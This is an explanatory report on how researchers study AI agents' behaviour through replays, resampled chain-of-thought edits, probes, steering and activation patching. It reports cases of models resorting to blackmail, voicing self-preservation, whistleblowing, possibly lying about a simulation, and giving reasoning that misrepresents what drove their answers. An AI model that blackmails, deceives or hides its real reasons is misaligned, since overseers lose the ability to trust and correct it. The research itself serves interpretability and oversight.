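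A pattern of responses also describes a tendency across runs, while investigators usually want to explain one run. Kimi K2.5 whistleblew 65% of the time with the ethical content and 35% without it. Depending on how chance affects each run, the ethical content could have made the difference in anywhere from 46% to 100% of the runs in which the model whistleblew, and the rates don't show which runs those were.

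A pattern measured at one moment may not hold for the whole run. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. Replays from the earlier point may therefore provide little evidence of the model's motives at the later one.

The definition also doesn't cover how the pattern arises. A learned habit of persisting and a deliberate decision to accept harm could produce the same responses in every condition tried so far, yet produce different responses in a new one or call for different training. Saying that a model lied or deceived itself is also a claim about its internals, because it compares what the model wrote with what it represented internally. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold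 a belief, and without an answer to that, it is unclear what evidence would show that Mythos 5 lied about the simulation.

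## What replays and access to activations add

Replays show how an agent responds to changes in its text or surroundings. The replays of Claude's attacks showed what would have stopped the models, but not what the models believed. Researchers need a model's activations to test a claim about what happens inside it.

### How to run a replay

A basic replay experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a saved point and restore the agent's full context, its files and other surroundings, and the same model version and settings.
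2. Sample many continuations without changing anything.
3. Change one element and sample the same number again.
4. Compare how often the agent takes the action of interest.

The unchanged baseline in step 2 shows how much the agent's choices vary by chance. It also tests whether the restoration is complete. If the agent almost never repeats what it did in the original run, either that run was unusual or something is missing from the restored version.

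In the earlier two-model example, the log could not show whether the summary steered the agent or merely shared a hidden cause with its action. Suppose a researcher restores the point just before the summary, then runs 50 replays with the summary set to "stuck" and 50 with it set to "tuning". These are the expected numbers of switches to beam search:

| How the agent works | Summary set to "stuck" | Summary set to "tuning" |
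|---|---|---|
| Common-cause model | 25 | 25 |
| Steering model | 41 | 9 |
| Steering in a quarter of runs, common cause in the rest | 29 | 21 |

If the summary has no effect, the two counts will usually differ by no more than about 10. A gap of 32 would therefore be strong evidence of an effect, but a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five takes about 150 replays per setting.

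The top row assumes that the agent redoes its hidden reasoning in every replay and half the time concludes that it is stuck. If the restored context already contains that conclusion, the agent will switch in about 45 replays under either summary. The counts still match, so the comparison between settings remains valid, but the result describes only that saved point. To draw conclusions about the agent in general, the researcher has to repeat the experiment from many saved points.

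### What gets in the way

Some runs can't be replayed. A provider may have retired the model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Hidden reasoning may be missing, or the provider's interface may discard it when a researcher edits the earlier history. The websites and databases the agent used also change after the run.

Even when the environment is available, a small change can soon make two runs too different to compare. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a web-browsing agent and deleted its chosen page element from its list of options. After a single step, the agent was usually on a very different page than in the original run. Researchers can avoid this by sampling only the next action, which requires the saved prompt and the model but no working environment. However, this doesn't show whether the agent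 would later have corrected itself.

Losing earlier reasoning matters less when the agent can work out its conclusions again. In *Computation, Not Memory*, an agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally switched one file between locked and unlocked, and announced which file had changed but not its new state. The announcements and commands stayed in the agent's prompt throughout, so it could work out which files were locked.

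Qwen3-8B aimed 22.8% of its attempted moves and deletions at locked files when it did not reason. Reasoning before each command cut that rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the scaffold deleted all earlier reasoning. Also keeping the earlier reasoning cut the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. But when the researchers doubled the episode length to sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

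A replay without the old reasoning may therefore reproduce a short run reasonably well if the agent can rederive what it needs, but it would do poorly on a run like the compacted coding session, where the agent had made a decision in its chain of thought and not yet acted on it.

### Edits that the model would not make

A researcher can test a sentence's effect by replacing it with a handwritten one. But the model might never write such a sentence at that point, and may ignore or correct it. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy. In their on-policy alternative, the model writes many candidates for the next sentence, and the researcher keeps those that express the intended meaning, such as doubt.

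They compared the two methods in scenarios where models resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, by inserting sentences that might discourage that behaviour. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or other runs, mostly changed the outcome very little. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. About 24% of the handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario had no visible effect even on the text right after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the original sentence did nothing. Resampling also has a weakness, because a sentence that the model writes to express doubt may introduce a new plan as well.

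A model can also bring back an idea after a researcher deletes it. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stayed out of the chain of thought. Statements about self-preservation stayed out after roughly one to four removals, and outcomes hardly changed in the continuations where nothing similar returned. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

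Some of the effect measured for plans probably comes from how the continuations were selected. The comparison uses only continuations in which the idea never returns, and a continuation that never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more convincing because the effect was tiny despite the same kind of selection.

Resampling can also trace an influence that the text never mentions. The researchers gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening into a prompt with no hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 answers at each length. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as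 the pasted text grew.

The hint therefore influenced the answer through the written reasoning, although no sentence in that reasoning mentioned the influence. A chain of thought can affect what a model does and still give readers the wrong explanation for that behavior.

### Controls for edited text

Deleting text changes more than its content. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow a conversation among several people and decide at each point whether to speak. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning.

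When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, which is the model's default when it doesn't reason. Much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning therefore came from disrupting its format, which pushed the model back to that default.

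Mendi and Bent estimate the effect of content as the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, and call it modest. But this compares only the first half of a chain of real reasoning with filler. The model may do most of its deciding in the second half, so the whole chain could have a much larger effect.

They also tried training with a reward for correct decisions that would have changed if the model's reasoning had been cut short. The content effect in the three resulting models was 6 to 11 points, no higher than before. A model can earn that reward if its decisions depend on reasoning being present, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

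More than one control may be necessary. *Computation, Not Memory* placed different texts before Qwen3-8B's next command in the same 400 saved prompts:

| Text before the command | Attempted moves and deletions | Attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning | 58 | 27 |
| Reasoning the model wrote in another episode | 28 | 23 |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 52 | 3 |

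The dots show that extra length did not help. The reasoning from another episode was fluent and about the right kind of task, but it did not help either, which suggests that the benefit came from the content of the model's reasoning about this particular history.

When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about whether a file was locked, the agent's move changed in just one pair of histories. Replacing the whole chain of reasoning changed the move in many more. The agent appears to follow the conclusion and the plan, so a researcher who edits one factual sentence may wrongly infer that the reasoning has no effect.

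### What a replay allows one to claim

With suitable controls, a replay supports a causal claim about the agent's input, such as that flat scores make the routing agent more likely to switch. It can also support a causal claim about written text, such as that the word "stuck" makes the agent more likely to switch. The experiments on strategy lock-in and on Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors produced claims about input.

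*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. Jia uses "causal" only for the effects of changing the prompt or saved state, and excludes conclusions about hidden mechanisms. The experiments test whether an agent's choice among six actions follows the one piece of information in its prompt that should decide it. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% of the time when Jia removed only that information.

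Even a large effect of this kind can come from copying. In a related test, the decisive information included the code for the right action, so the models could copy it. GPT-5.4 mini chose correctly every time, but when the information came from a different event, it followed that information instead in 95.8% of cases.

### Reading activations and changing them

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b from labelled examples and estimates

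P(property) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Even a very accurate estimate is only a correlation.

Steering changes the activations during a run, often by adding some multiple of the probe's weights:

h′ = h + αw.

If the agent's choices change as a result, that direction has a causal effect.

Patching instead copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could run the routing prompt once with flat scores and once with rising ones, then repeat the rising run with some activations from the flat run. If x is the log-probability of choosing beam search, the share of the difference that the copied activations account for is

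R = (x with patch − x rising) / (x flat − x rising).

A value near 0 means they made little difference, and a value near 1 means they reproduced nearly all the effect of the flat scores.

### More accurate than the model's own reports

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probes with models' own answers. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to find the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to recover hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the activations just before each move, and also asked the models for the same facts in words.

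The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary linear probe and used a cruder readout.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on many games with known answers to turn activations into an estimate, while the models had no such practice at putting their estimates into words. But that training does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. A similar predictor trained on the facts stated in the prompt came close to the probe when estimating the opponent's strategy, but was near chance for the game's equilibrium, which takes more than a linear calculation. The models had evidently computed something useful that their answers did not convey.

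All of this evidence is correlational. To test causation, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different estimate, such as that an opponent held a stronger card, and checked whether they then played more as they did when the opponent really had one. In the two-action games, steering moved play in the right direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker. It also failed in The Chameleon, probably because the readout of the secret word was already poor.

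The researchers also calculated that playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have improved the model's expected payoff in about 95% of the two-action games. This calculation changes nothing inside the model, so it shows that useful information was available but not why the model failed to use it. Part of the reason was a bias towards the letter A. The models usually chose the best action when it was labelled A, but did so much less reliably when it was labelled B.

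### Predicting a program before the agent writes it

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) also applied probes to coding agents. They recorded activations from two open-weight models in 22,714 runs and tested the program after every edit. The probes estimated whether the current program passed all its tests, scoring up to 0.83 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also predicted better than chance whether the program would pass later in the run, up to about 25 steps ahead.

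Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate programs they have not yet written, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. For one of the models, the probes' scores on the two benchmarks fell from 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later. The median run also had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program 25 steps later will often be the same one. A probe that detected only the current program's quality would then seem to predict the quality of a later one. Scoring the probes only on cases where an edit changed the test result in between would remove this problem.

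The activations might also reflect how hard the task is. Easy tasks tend to end with a working program, so a probe could predict success even if the agent had no plan. The researchers kept each task's runs together when they divided the data, which stops the probe from memorising tasks, but it could still recognise easy ones. They say the results are not causal and leave steering to future work.

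As a control, Mendi and Bent trained an ordinary text classifier on the conversation and compared it with a probe on the model's activations from before it began to reason. The classifier scored 0.63 at predicting the model's later decision and the probe scored 0.66, so the activations added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the text. The probe was still near 0.66 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.98 at the end.

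This is consistent with a decision made late in the reasoning rather than before it, at least in these short test conversations. In full conversations, the activations contained a modest extra signal before the reasoning began. The score at the end also needs careful interpretation, because the model has written its argument by then and a probe may just recover the content of that text.

### When the model has the information but acts on something else

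In *Computation, Not Memory*, Qwen3-8B was almost always right when asked whether a file was locked, if the lock had not changed since the prompt last stated it. Yet when the model ran without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files that the prompt had last described as locked and whose locks had not changed since. Evidently, the agent could answer a question about a file correctly and still not use that information when choosing a command.

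The researchers used patching to see why. They took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and ended each with either a question about the lock or a request for the next command. They then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked one. When the prompt ended with a request for a command, activations from the earlier history reproduced up to 57% of the difference. When it ended with a question, most of the effect came from activations at the words of the question.

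This is causal evidence that the answer and the action depend on different parts of the model's processing. It is also a reason to distrust interviews with agents, because a correct answer about the situation may not show what guided the action. The experiment covers single decisions made without reasoning, in two small models.

Aghzal and colleagues got a stronger result from steering. In 32.6% of its actions, their web agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, tried to use page elements that did not exist. A probe predicted these errors with a score of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction prevented up to 85% of them but caused errors in 7% of previously valid actions.

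Then the researchers changed the text format of the list of available actions, and both the probe and the steering became much less effective. The task was the same, so the direction did not represent "this element does not exist" in any general sense.

Changes to activations can also be off-policy, like handwritten sentences. When the researchers multiplied one layer's output by ten, the agent produced a name beginning "VAR-1000000000". Its ordinary mistakes were plausible names, such as a search box that the page lacked, so causing this new kind of failure reveals little about how the model normally fails. If pushing activations along a probe's direction has no effect, as in some of the strategic games, the model may not use the information the probe detects, or it may use it in a form that the probe captured only partly.

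### Which evidence comes first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes, wants or intends. They criticise studies that find a state in the activations and check it against a list of criteria. To count as a belief, for example, the state should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, appear across subjects and guide what the model does.

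Friedman and Duede's main objection is that different mental states can pass the same test. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as when someone plans a delivery round on the assumption that no road is closed. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to fit with other assumptions, but it changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence. To tell which one an agent has, they would vary the stakes and the evidence across many situations and watch what the agent does.

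They borrow a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers had long tested electric fish with signals that covered the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produces much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. Testing with localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed.

The result with the reformatted action list supports the claim of fragility. But the argument applies mostly to probes tested in too few situations, and researchers can record activations while they vary the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing, and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation.

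The opposing view is that only evidence about the mechanism can settle a claim about cognition, because systems that behave alike may work differently inside. Aghzal and colleagues defend a moderate version. They agree that behavioural tests are necessary, but say these tests show only that an agent fails and when, not what in its internal computation causes the failure. They add that tests can miss rare failures, which researchers might catch by monitoring the mechanism that produces them.

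Part of this disagreement is about what the word "belief" means. Some philosophers hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it has that belief, along with some desires and a degree of rationality. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

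For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. By the predictive definition, these models have beliefs, and researchers can establish this without examining activations.

The same results do not show that one state in the model produced all 16 answers. Each answer came from a separate call, so the model could have assessed the patient afresh every time. Its answers would still agree, because the patient's details were the same. Someone who thinks a belief is an internal state that causes behaviour would need to find that state and change it.

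*Position* suggests using behavioural tests to identify a pattern and research on mechanisms to explain how the model produces it. It also warns that findings about mechanisms are hard to turn into descriptions that hold in other environments. Combining the two methods seems right for testing the claim that the routing agent "realised" it was stuck. Replays would have to come first, to check that the agent responds to flat scores and not to, say, the number of versions it has written. Otherwise a probe might find a direction for "many attempts so far" and the researcher would label it "stuck".

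After that, replays can't test the claim any further, and the researcher would have to steer the activations towards "stuck" and away from it. As a control, the researcher would steer them in a random direction by the same amount. The effect would also have to persist when the prompt presents the scores differently.
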